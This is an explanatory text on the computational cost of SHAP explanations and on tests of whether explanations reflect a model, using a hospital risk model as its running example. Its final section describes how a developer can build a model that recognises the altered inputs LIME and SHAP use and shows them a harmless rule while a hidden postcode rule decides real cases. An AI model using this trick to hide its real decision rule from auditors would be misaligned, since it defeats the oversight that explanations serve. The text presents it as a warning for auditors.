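Each feature is either known or not, so 20 features give $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 subsets. At 100 evaluations per subset and 1,000 evaluations per second, computing exact Shapley values for one patient would take about 105 million evaluations, or 29 hours. A twenty-first feature would double that. If the hospital samples 2,048 subsets instead, each explanation takes 204,800 evaluations, or about 205 seconds. Explaining the results of 10,000 patients a day would still take nearly 24 days of computing, so 24 machines would have to run around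 the clock.

These figures assume one evaluation at a time, but most models can process many records together (batching). If the hospital's model can process 1,000 records in 10 milliseconds, $P$ is effectively 100. Each patient then takes about 2 seconds, and one machine finishes all 10,000 in under six hours. Exact values would still take 17 minutes per patient and four months for the whole group.

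How much time batching saves depends on the model and the chip. A large image network may use the chip's full capacity on only a few images, and preparing the altered copies can take longer than running the model on them. Timing a real batch from start to finish is therefore safer than multiplying the time for one evaluation. Batching does little to speed up a counterfactual search, because each step depends on the previous result.

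The hospital could also use fewer background records. Using a single reference patient would cut the unbatched time from 205 seconds to 2, but it would change what the scores mean. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this fixed-reference version as efficient but highly sensitive to the reference chosen. Using ten records instead of 100 would cut the time tenfold without changing the version of the method, but the averages would be noisier.

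### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

For some models, an algorithm can find exact Shapley values without going through every subset. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) identified these models in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* by proving that, if the features are independent, exact SHAP scores are as hard to compute as the model's average output. Anyone who has the scores can find the average by subtraction, because the scores add up to the model's output for a patient minus its average output. To find the scores from averages, the researchers calculated the average output under several shifted sets of feature probabilities, which gave them enough equations to solve for the scores.

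The average output of a linear regression is easy to find because it equals the output for the average patient. For a decision tree, we multiply the value of each leaf by the probability of reaching it and add up the results. Logistic regression is harder because it passes a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. For example, two patients with sums of 0 and 4 have risks of 50% and 98%, which average 74%, but a patient with the average sum of 2 has a risk of 88%. The average output depends on how often each possible sum occurs, and the number of possible sums can double with each added feature.

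Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that the exact calculation is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with S-shaped activation functions. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

Real features are rarely independent, which makes SHAP values harder to compute. In the simplest model of dependence, called naive Bayes, one underlying variable such as "infected" affects all the features, which are otherwise independent. Under this model, computing SHAP values is intractable even for linear regression. The calculation is also #P-hard when the probabilities come directly from the rows of a data set. All these results concern the version of SHAP that fills in missing values from records similar to the case being explained. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*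 (2025) extends the analysis to other versions and shows that the difficulty depends on the combination of version, model type and data distribution. A vendor who advertises "exact SHAP" should therefore state all three.

Hardness results describe how the work grows in the worst case and do not rule out computing exact values for a small model. Twelve features have only 4,096 subsets. The hospital could evaluate all of them in seven minutes per patient, or in about four seconds with batching.

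### Why decision trees are an exception

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for decision trees, computes the scores from the tree's structure instead of running the model on altered records. This works because each leaf depends on only a few features.

Suppose one leaf of a decision tree predicts an 80% risk for patients over 70 with a potassium reading above 6, and every other leaf predicts zero. Among past patients, 10% have such a reading and 30% are over 70, independently of each other. For a patient who meets both conditions, the expected output is 2.4% with neither feature known, 24% with potassium alone, 8% with age alone and 80% with both. The Shapley formula gives potassium 46.8 percentage points and age 30.8. The other 18 features score zero because the leaf's conditions do not involve them, so the calculation needs only four subsets of features instead of about a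 million.

A tree with six levels of questions tests at most six features on the way to any leaf, so each leaf involves at most 64 subsets of features. TreeSHAP arranges the sums to need even fewer steps. The Shapley values of a sum can be found by adding the Shapley values of its parts, so the method can add the scores over all the leaves and then over hundreds of trees. Ciaperoni, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Cancer Drug Response Prediction*, call TreeSHAP the only implementation of SHAP that scales to thousands of genes.

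Many tree ensembles add up their trees' outputs on the log-odds scale and then convert the total to a probability with the same S-shaped curve as logistic regression. For these models, the quickly computed scores explain the log-odds, so the hospital cannot relabel them as percentage points of risk.

"TreeSHAP" can also refer to different calculations. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* describes it as usually filling in missing features without regard to the known ones. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, say that it takes the known features into account and that its results therefore usually differ from those of sampling methods. The SHAP library, the standard software for these methods, offers both modes. Van den Broeck and colleagues also give an example in which the published algorithm does not return the exact values it was meant to, and their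 hardness result for data sets implies that no fast correction exists. A difference between TreeSHAP and a sampled estimate may therefore come from different definitions rather than sampling error, so the hospital should record which mode it used.

### Sampling subsets more efficiently

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's reweighted version of LIME's regression, works for any model. It estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of subsets, drawing very small and very large ones more often because they have the most influence on the result. With 20 features, about 15% of the draws have one known feature, 15% have 19 and only 3% have ten. Only 40 subsets have one or 19 known features, so with plain random sampling about 600 of 2,048 draws would fall on those 40. The SHAP library avoids the repeats by evaluating every subset of a given size when the limit on evaluations allows.

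Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced this rule of thumb with one from regression theory. Their method, Leverage SHAP, chooses subsets according to how much each one matters to the fit. This makes every subset size, from one known feature to all but one, equally likely, so with 20 features each size gets about 5% of the draws. The number of subsets needed then grows roughly as $n\log n$ for $n$ features. Going from 20 features to 40 multiplies the work of exact computation by about a million but multiplies $n\log n$ by only about 2.5.

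In Musco and Witter's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's Kernel SHAP on average. The advantage was largest when there were many features relative to the number of subsets, and when the outputs for the subsets were noisy estimates, as they are with a limited set of background records. Leverage SHAP is guaranteed only to produce scores that will probably fit the model's outputs nearly as well as the true scores would. This limits the average squared error but does not ensure that two features with similar scores are ranked in the right order.

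Paired sampling improves either method without extra computation. Whenever it evaluates a subset, it also evaluates the opposite subset, in which the known and unknown features change places. Methods that add features one at a time in a random order can similarly pair each order with its reverse. In the two-feature example that introduced Shapley values, whichever feature came second got the extra 20 points from the combination, so averaging an order and its reverse splits those points evenly, as the exact formula does.

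Mayer and Wüthrich proved that one order of the features and its reverse give exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. For the hospital's model, that takes 40 subsets, or 4 seconds without batching. The hospital won't know in advance whether the condition holds, but it can check by trying a second random order and its reverse with the same background records. If the scores change, some interaction involves three or more features. If they stay the same, trying a few more orders would give stronger evidence that the condition holds.

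Otherwise, accuracy improves slowly as more subsets are sampled. Mayer and Wüthrich ran Kernel SHAP 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes on a small example with four features. The spread of the estimates shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of subsets, as their theory predicts. Sampling 65,536 subsets instead of 256 therefore took 256 times the computation but cut the spread by a factor of only 16. At this rate, matching the halving of error that Musco and Witter report would take at least twice as many subsets.

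### Choosing subsets as the results come in

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose the next subset of features to evaluate, whereas the methods above fix their sampling rule in advance. It maintains a statistical model that predicts the output from which features are known and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then evaluates the subset that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. This reduces the number of evaluations needed, but choosing the subsets takes time, and one run of 2,048 evaluations could take up to 23 hours.

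The method in *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of choice 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy overall. It evaluates subsets in opposite pairs and models only the difference between the two outputs, which is all that affects the Shapley values. It also updates its statistical model less often. The tests compared seven estimators on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features, repeating each run 30 times. Averaged over the 14 tasks that reached the largest budget, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 subsets. It matched the accuracy of the next best method, OddSHAP, with as few as half the evaluations. The results were less consistent on small tasks. On a credit data set with 20 features, the same number as in the hospital example, ShapleyOG's average rank among the seven estimators was 1.6 at 2,048 subsets.

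Choosing subsets adaptively saves time overall only if each subset takes long enough to evaluate. Given the same total time, ShapleyOG outperformed all the other methods tested when each subset took a tenth of a second or more, but OddSHAP was faster at a hundredth of a second. Without batching, the hospital's subsets take a tenth of a second each. Halving their number would save about 100 seconds per patient, and choosing them would take less than a minute. With batching, the whole sampled explanation takes only 2 seconds, so an adaptive method would save little.

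*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called EASE. The method evaluates a first batch of subsets and uses the results to approximate the model with a simpler one whose Shapley values are easy to compute. It then samples where the approximation is poor and uses the new results to correct the scores. Liu and colleagues report lower error than existing estimators for the same number of evaluations. Because the sampling rule is fixed after the first batch, the remaining evaluations can run in parallel, so EASE is easier to combine with batching than a method that chooses one pair at a time.

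### Grouping features, training an explainer and selecting cases

Doctors already think of many laboratory values in groups, such as kidney or liver tests. If the hospital sorts its 20 features into six groups and treats each group as one feature, there are only 64 subsets. Computing exact scores then takes about 6 seconds per patient without batching.

Grouping findings gives a less detailed explanation, and a group's score can differ from the sum of its members' individual scores. Suppose a model raises an alarm only when three findings are all present. Scored individually, each finding gets a third of the credit. If the hospital groups the first two, their combined share falls from two thirds to half, and the third finding gets the other half. Because the choice of groups affects the scores, the hospital should make it on clinical grounds before seeing any of them.

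An amortised explainer moves most of the cost to a training phase. The hospital trains a second model, usually a neural network, to take a patient's record and return all 20 scores at once. The training doesn't need a collection of finished SHAP explanations. In the version that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use, the explainer learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

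Here $v_x(S)$ is the risk model's expected output for patient $x$ when only the features in $S$ are known, $\hat\phi_i(x)$ is the explainer's score for feature $i$, and $\pi(S)$ is Kernel SHAP's weight for $S$. In each training step, the computer picks patients and subsets, then adjusts the explainer if the scores of the known features don't add up to the change in the model's output. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the explainer, which is fast enough for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

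Training the explainer on a million combinations of patient and subset would take 100 million evaluations, or 28 hours at the hospital's unbatched speed. Sampled explanations for about 490 patients take the same number of evaluations, so a hospital with 10,000 patients a day would save that many within hours, not counting the computation needed to fit the explainer. The hospital has to repeat the training whenever the risk model changes.

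The scores are predictions, and some are wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared their explainers with Kernel SHAP run on many samples. Agreement was best for the version of SHAP that replaces missing values with zero, where the two methods chose the same top feature about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients each day would get a different top feature from the one Kernel SHAP would choose. The tests covered five data sets, mostly financial, and two types of model, so a hospital needs to measure the agreement on its own patients. It should check rare conditions separately, because the explainer has had few examples of them to learn from.

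Reducing $N$ is simpler. A doctor may need an explanation only when the estimate is close to the treatment threshold. If 500 of the 10,000 patients meet that condition, sampled explanations for them take about 28 hours of computing without batching, which two machines can finish in a day. However, the hospital would never see explanations for confident estimates, and a model that relies on a scanner's marker can be confidently wrong. Adding 100 randomly chosen patients a day would reveal some of those cases and take less than six hours of extra computing.

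### Memory limits in genomic data

When data has thousands of features, an explanation method can run out of memory before its running time becomes a problem. Ciaperoni and colleagues studied models that use gene activity to predict how cancer cells respond to a drug. Their data covered about 18,000 genes but only around 500 cell lines per drug. Their explanation method builds on an earlier one called ILLUME, which trains a network to compress each cell's gene readings into a few combined features. It then uses those features to fit a simple model, such as a shallow decision tree, to the drug predictions, and translates the result back into genes.

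ILLUME compresses each cell's data differently, so its network has to produce a full table of weights for every cell. With ten combined features and 18,000 genes, even a single-layer network would have over 3 billion parameters. ILLUME also tracks how each combined feature responds to each gene, to keep similar cells from getting very different explanations. Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ILLUME+, which approximates the network with much smaller tables and checks the responses in random directions instead of one gene at a time.

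| Peak graphics memory during training | 100 genes | 250 genes | 500 genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.88 GB | 2.22 GB | 4.50 GB |
| ILLUME+ | 0.39 GB | 0.56 GB | 1.14 GB |

Most of the memory saving comes from the random-direction check. Without it, ILLUME+ needed 4.32 GB for 500 genes. After training, each explanation takes almost no time, so the main limit is memory during training. The measurements stop at 500 genes, but if memory kept growing in proportion, ILLUME+ with the check would need about 41 GB for all 18,000.

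Ciaperoni and colleagues first used a selection algorithm to discard genes that did not help to predict the response. This reduces memory use and computing time, but discarded genes cannot appear in any explanation. In one example, they compared their map of interacting genes with a public database of protein networks. Five genes from the database were missing from the map, four because the selection step had removed them.

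### Costs for large language models

Each evaluation of a large language model is a full request, often to a paid service. Malmqvist (2026), in *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, used Kernel SHAP to measure how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected the accuracy of five models, including OpenAI's o3. For each of 285 exam questions, the study sampled 200 subsets of the adjectives, which took 57,000 requests per model. With follow-up experiments, the study made about 1.4 million requests in total. If requests run one at a time and take two seconds each, one question takes nearly seven minutes and the whole study about a month.

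Even so, 200 subsets is a small number for 100 features, and each request returned only "right" or "wrong", which carries less information than a probability. Malmqvist acknowledges that the scores of mid-ranking adjectives are noisy but considers 200 subsets enough for the strongest ones, because the top ten for every model passed a significance test. That test is weaker than it looks, since the study picked the top ten from the same results it tested.

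A second set of questions gave rankings almost unrelated to the first, with a correlation of 0.019 for Llama 3 70B. Malmqvist concludes that the influential adjectives depend on the task. Sampling noise could produce the same pattern, and repeating the measurement on the same questions would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Rankings that change between runs

The usual sign of too small a budget is a ranking that changes when the hospital explains the same patient again with different random subsets. Suppose potassium's true score is 5 points and age's is 4. The next table assumes that each estimate has a spread of 0.5 points with 2,048 subsets, the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the spread follows the square-root rule.

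| Subsets | Spread of each score | Chance that two runs rank the features differently |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 point | 36% |
| 2,048 | 0.5 points | 14% |
| 8,192 | 0.25 points | under 1% |

Before release, the hospital can measure how much its explanations vary by explaining 50 patients ten times each, with new random subsets and background records for each run. This takes 28 hours without batching and about 17 minutes with it. If the top features change too often, the hospital can raise the sampling budget or show the two features that swap places as tied. More formal measures of stability serve the same purpose, but counting changed rankings is enough to reveal a budget that is far too small.

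Fixing the random seed, the number that determines which subsets the computer draws, can hide sampling error because every run then returns the same scores, including the same errors. A forensic laboratory needs to record the seed so that an opposing expert can reproduce its result, but it should also report how much the scores vary under other seeds. Once trained, an amortised explainer makes no random draws, so repeating an explanation does not reveal its errors. To check for them, the hospital has to compare some of its scores with sampled estimates that use many more subsets than usual.

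## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

An explanation that barely varies between runs may still reflect the model poorly. Four tests help the hospital check this, ordered so that the early ones can rule a method out before anyone spends time on the later ones. The hospital first replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, then plants a shortcut to see whether the method finds it, then deletes features in order of rank, and finally recomputes the explanations after small changes.

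### Randomising the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed the weight test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The tester computes heat maps for a sample of images, replaces the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers, and computes the maps again. The tester then randomises the earlier layers one at a time, back to the input, recomputing the maps after each. A fully randomised network has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same throughout can't depend on what the network learned. We can compare two maps by ranking the pixels in each by score and calculating how well the rankings agree. This rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

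Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which draws outlines without using any model. On a chest X-ray, such a map could clearly trace the ribs and heart whatever the network had learned.

Judging maps by eye is not enough to test whether they reflect the model. In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the signs of the scores.

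Adebayo and colleagues also tested the methods on a second network, which they trained on images with randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. If a map of a CT scan looks the same for a network trained this way as for one trained on the correct labels, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses. Label shuffling also suits tree ensembles, which have no layers of weights to randomise.

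*FedXCrop* (2026) applied the weight test to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. It compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The table shows the rank correlation with the original map.

| Layers randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
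| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

A network with a random classifier produces output that has no useful connection with disease, yet the SmoothGrad maps were close to the originals. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test.

The field has no agreed pass mark. A hospital might require the correlation to fall below 0.3 once the whole network is random, and use about 200 images, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) did. It should also compare the maps of several random networks with one another, as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) did with five random versions of a weather model. If two networks that have learned nothing produce similar maps, the similarity must come from the input, the network's design or the method itself.

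Later work found reasons to distrust both passes and failures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images in the 2018 experiments were too simple. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a correct map of the trained network and a map of a random network may both highlight the digit. They therefore put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. The maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for an untrained network covered both objects. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

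Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems. One concerns structural similarity (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images look. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor tiny. A useless map can therefore get an excellent result, and gradient maps, which often resemble noise, have an unfair advantage.

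The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In some networks, shortcut connections also carry signals past the randomised layer, and the outputs change little.

The choice of measure can also cause problems. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports that the correlation for a steering model was still 0.56 after full randomisation, although it had dropped as low as 0.44 partway through. For another driving network, the randomised maps were almost uniform, so the rank correlation was undefined.

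The weight test is therefore useful for raising doubts about a method, but not for ranking the methods that pass. A method that fails on simple images is worth retesting on images with several objects before the hospital rejects it.

### Planting a known shortcut

In the next test, the hospital trains a model to rely on a known feature, then checks whether the explanation method points to that feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of every child in the pre-puberty group, one of five bone-age groups, so that a network could recognise that group by the tag alone.

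Before testing an explanation method, the researchers checked that the network had learned to rely on the tag. They took images that the network had not assigned to the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and measured the share that it then moved into that group. They accepted a network as a shortcut model if the share was above 0.85, and as a normal model if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut they tested. Suppose the hospital trains a copy of its pneumonia classifier on films with a planted marker. If adding the marker to 1,000 films that the copy classifies as clear makes it classify 900 of them as pneumonia, the share is 0.90 and the copy qualifies as a shortcut model.

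The table gives the average SSIM for the bone-age tag. An ideal map here is one that highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model against normal model, on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

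All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but also when it did not, and for the plain gradient the difference was only 0.09. A bright spot on a scanner's marker is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses the marker, and the hospital still needs to paint out the marker and run the classifier again. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, the third kind of shortcut in the study after tags and stripes.

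The last row of the table represents someone who doesn't suspect the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person, but the similarity values alone don't establish this. The paper treats values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ, and the values don't measure whether anyone would recognise the difference as a sign of a shortcut.

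Researchers asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. The explanations lowered their confidence but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only the users of TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user names, gave it a 2.

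Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on maps from networks it had not encountered, depending on the shortcut, compared with 50% for guessing. The images were simple drawn shapes, so the result may not hold for X-rays, and few hospitals could train 200 networks to repeat the test. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the SSIM measure can overstate similarity. In a constructed example, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal map.

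Counting how often the maps highlight the marker is easier to interpret. The hospital could set its own limits, requiring the planted marker to be among the top-scoring regions in at least 90% of the shortcut model's maps and in no more than 10% of the normal model's maps of the same films. Passing shows only that the method can find that kind of shortcut in a retrained copy, so the hospital should plant several kinds, including a faint one that affects the whole image.

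For tables of measurements, a version of this test takes less work because it needs no training. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes it as a white-box check, which applies the explanation method to a model whose reasoning is already known. The hospital can write a formula that uses only potassium and age, run its SHAP software on it, and see whether any of the other 18 features gets a nonzero score.

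### Deleting and inserting features by rank

Deletion and insertion tests run the actual model on altered inputs. The deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the output after each removal until none are left. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. The results are usually summarized as the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

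Suppose a model has four features and gives a patient a risk of 90%.

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the explanation's order | 90% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.38 |
| In a random order | 90% | 80% | 60% | 35% | 10% | 0.56 |

The explanation's order gives the smaller area, as it should. A reasonable pass criterion is that, for most patients, the explanation beats nearly all of, say, 100 random orders. For images, it should also beat a map that ignores the model, such as one that always highlights the centre.

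The main weakness is that deletion creates inputs unlike the training data. If a classifier was trained on ordinary chest films and its estimate falls when black squares cover the lungs, the squares may have removed the evidence, or the classifier may respond unpredictably to squares. Suppose the classifier bases its estimate on the scanner's marker in the corner. Deleting the marker lowers the estimate from 90% to 50%, but blacking out the middle of the chest produces an image so unusual that the estimate falls to 30%. The test would then score a map that highlights the chest above one that correctly highlights the marker.

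Altering a record can also make it impossible. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose multi-organ failure causes a cardiac arrest. Deleting the arrest while keeping the organ failure may change the predicted outcome, but it breaks the connection between the two events. The paper's method avoids this by drawing altered event sequences from a simulator of the process, so the model receives only sequences that could occur. To use it, a hospital would need such a simulator or enough data to build one.

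An easier precaution is to replace image regions with a blurred copy, as Binder and colleagues did to keep the pictures closer to real ones. The hospital can repeat the test with blurring, average grey and patches from other films, and accept a result only if it holds for all three. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top features from the training images as well and retraining the model. The retrained model has seen such altered images before, but it is not the original model and may have learned to use whatever features remained.

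Deletion also underrates features that duplicate each other. If a model raises an alarm when either of two blood tests is abnormal, and both are, removing one doesn't change the output. The output falls only when both are removed, so a ranking that correctly puts both near the top still scores poorly at first.

### Recomputing with new seeds and slightly changed inputs

The hospital can test two kinds of stability. It can rerun the explanation for the same patient with a new random seed, which measures sampling error. It can also explain the prediction for a patient whose values differ from the first patient's by no more than ordinary measurement error. For an X-ray, that difference might be a shift of a few pixels.

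Overlap between the lists of top features is easy to calculate. Suppose the first run ranks potassium, age, creatinine, lactate and heart rate highest, and the second ranks potassium, age, lactate, sodium and haemoglobin highest. The lists share three features and contain seven different ones between them, so the overlap is

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}=\frac{3}{7}=0.43.$$

Replacing one of five features lowers the overlap from 1 to 4/6, or 0.67, so the measure is stricter than it looks. Two lists of five drawn at random from 20 features have an average overlap of about 0.15, and they share three or more features about 7% of the time. Sharing three features, an overlap of 0.43, is better than chance but too low for a doctor who will act on the third or fourth feature in the list. A hospital that displays five features might require an average overlap of 0.8, and display only the top two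 if the average is lower.

A change in the explanation isn't always a fault. If a slightly higher potassium reading takes the patient across a threshold in the model, the explanation ought to change. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues allow for this by dividing the change in the scores by the change in the output:

$$\frac{\lVert\phi(x+\epsilon)-\phi(x)\rVert}{|f(x+\epsilon)-f(x)|+\delta}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of scores, $\epsilon$ is the small change to the input, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the scores move by 6 points while the risk moves by 1, the ratio is about 6, which suggests an unstable explanation. If the risk moves by 12 instead, the ratio is about 0.5. When the risk hardly moves, the ratio depends mostly on $\delta$, so the hospital has to report the value it used.

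In a comparison of eight versions of the Shapley value, those that concentrated the scores on a few features did better on insertion tests but were more sensitive to small changes. The more stable versions spread the scores more widely and did better on deletion tests. A hospital that wants a short list of features may therefore have to accept a less stable one.

Several recent papers present stability as an advantage of a new method. Yaacov and colleagues report that their explanations were generally more stable and shorter than those of LIME and SHAP on 22 data sets. Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, criticise LIME and SHAP for their sensitivity to background data, sampling budgets and correlated features, and propose a score that measures a feature's influence over a whole data set. For a feature with values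 $x_j$ and model outputs $y_j$ over $n$ cases, the basic score is

$$\frac{n\,[(\bar x-m)^2+(\bar y-m)^2]}{\sum_j (x_j-m)^2+\sum_j (y_j-m)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages and $m$ is the midpoint between them. Sengupta and colleagues describe this as measuring how the feature varies with the output. However, no term in the formula combines a patient's feature value with the same patient's output. If we shuffled the outputs among the patients, every sum would stay the same and so would the score. It can be very stable because it ignores the relationship it is supposed to measure.

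An explanation that ignores the model, such as the output of an edge detector, can also be stable, so stability should count in a method's favour only after the method has passed the earlier tests.

### Why methods disagree about the same output

Two methods can pass all these tests and still rank a patient's features differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, which first circulated in 2022. They interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods on four data sets. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners usually resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb.

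Explanation methods disagree partly because they measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the patient's values, whereas SHAP describes the effect of replacing them. Sampling error also causes differences, as does the way a method fills in absent features, which can change the scores even when the calculation is exact.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 30% if systolic blood pressure is high and 10% if it is low, and ignores diastolic pressure. Half of past patients have high values for both pressures, and half have low values for both. The table shows the Shapley values, in percentage points, for a patient with high values for both.

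| How the method fills in an absent value | Systolic | Diastolic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline: low for both | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed baseline: high for both | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal sampling: from any past patient | 10 | 0 |
| Conditional sampling: from patients who share the known value | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, diastolic pressure gets half the credit although the model never uses it. If we know only that the patient's diastolic pressure is high, the systolic pressure must be high too, so the expected risk rises from 20% to 30%. Conditional sampling shows what we can infer about the output from each measurement. That may interest a doctor, but it could lead an engineer to look for a fault in the wrong input.

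Marginal sampling gives the unused feature a score of zero. It also creates impossible pairs of pressures, which do no harm in this example but can make a complex model behave erratically. Some versions of SHAP draw each absent value from a different patient, which also breaks the connections between the absent features. Conditional sampling avoids impossible patients, but the distributions it requires are hard to estimate when there are many features.

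A fixed baseline should match the question the explanation answers. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that a credit refusal notice should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. By the same reasoning, a hospital explaining why a patient crossed the treatment threshold could use a patient just below it as the baseline.

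Averaging conflicting explanations doesn't help, because the methods measure different things and the average doesn't correspond to any of them. The hospital should decide which method and which replacement values for removed inputs suit its claim before it sees any scores.

### When the tests disagree

The tests can also give conflicting results. Guided backpropagation failed the 2018 weight test, but it scored highest for highlighting a planted tag and clearly outperformed plain gradients and integrated gradients in the deletion-style experiments of Binder and colleagues. In the tag experiment, it also gave the most false alarms of the four methods, so its success there may partly reflect a tendency to highlight any sharp-edged object.

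Shanklin and colleagues examine eight measures of faithfulness, all of which run the model on altered inputs, and sort them into three groups by what they test. The first group tests whether the explanation's scores predict how the output changes. The second tests whether the output falls when the top features are removed. The third tests whether the top features are enough to keep the output high, or whether changing the remaining features leaves the output unchanged.

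An example from the paper shows how the results can conflict. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, bringing the total to 9.5. The next table compares two explanations that each give two reasons.

| Reasons named | Fall in the score if we remove them | Score if we keep only them |
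|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and recent applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and missed payment | 7 | 3 |

The second explanation does better when the named reasons are removed, because correcting the short history also cancels the effect of high credit use. The first does better when only the named reasons are kept, and also under Shapley values, which split the 4 points between history and credit use, giving each only 2.

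Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on how the explanation will be used. An applicant looking for errors in her record needs to know which corrections would help most, so the removal measure suits her better. An engineer who wants to know whether a detector could recognise a pedestrian from the legs alone needs the measure that keeps only the named features. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't test whether the choice improves anyone's decisions. The argument still gives the hospital a reason to name its measure in advance, since a vendor could otherwise run all eight and report the best result.

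### Models built to produce harmless explanations

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer can build a model that misleads both methods. LIME and SHAP run the model mostly on altered copies of records, which, as described above, often look different from real ones. The developer can therefore add a component that recognises the copies. It sends real records to a rule that uses, say, the patient's postcode, and altered copies to a harmless rule based on blood tests. The explanation then describes the harmless rule, although the postcode rule makes every real decision.

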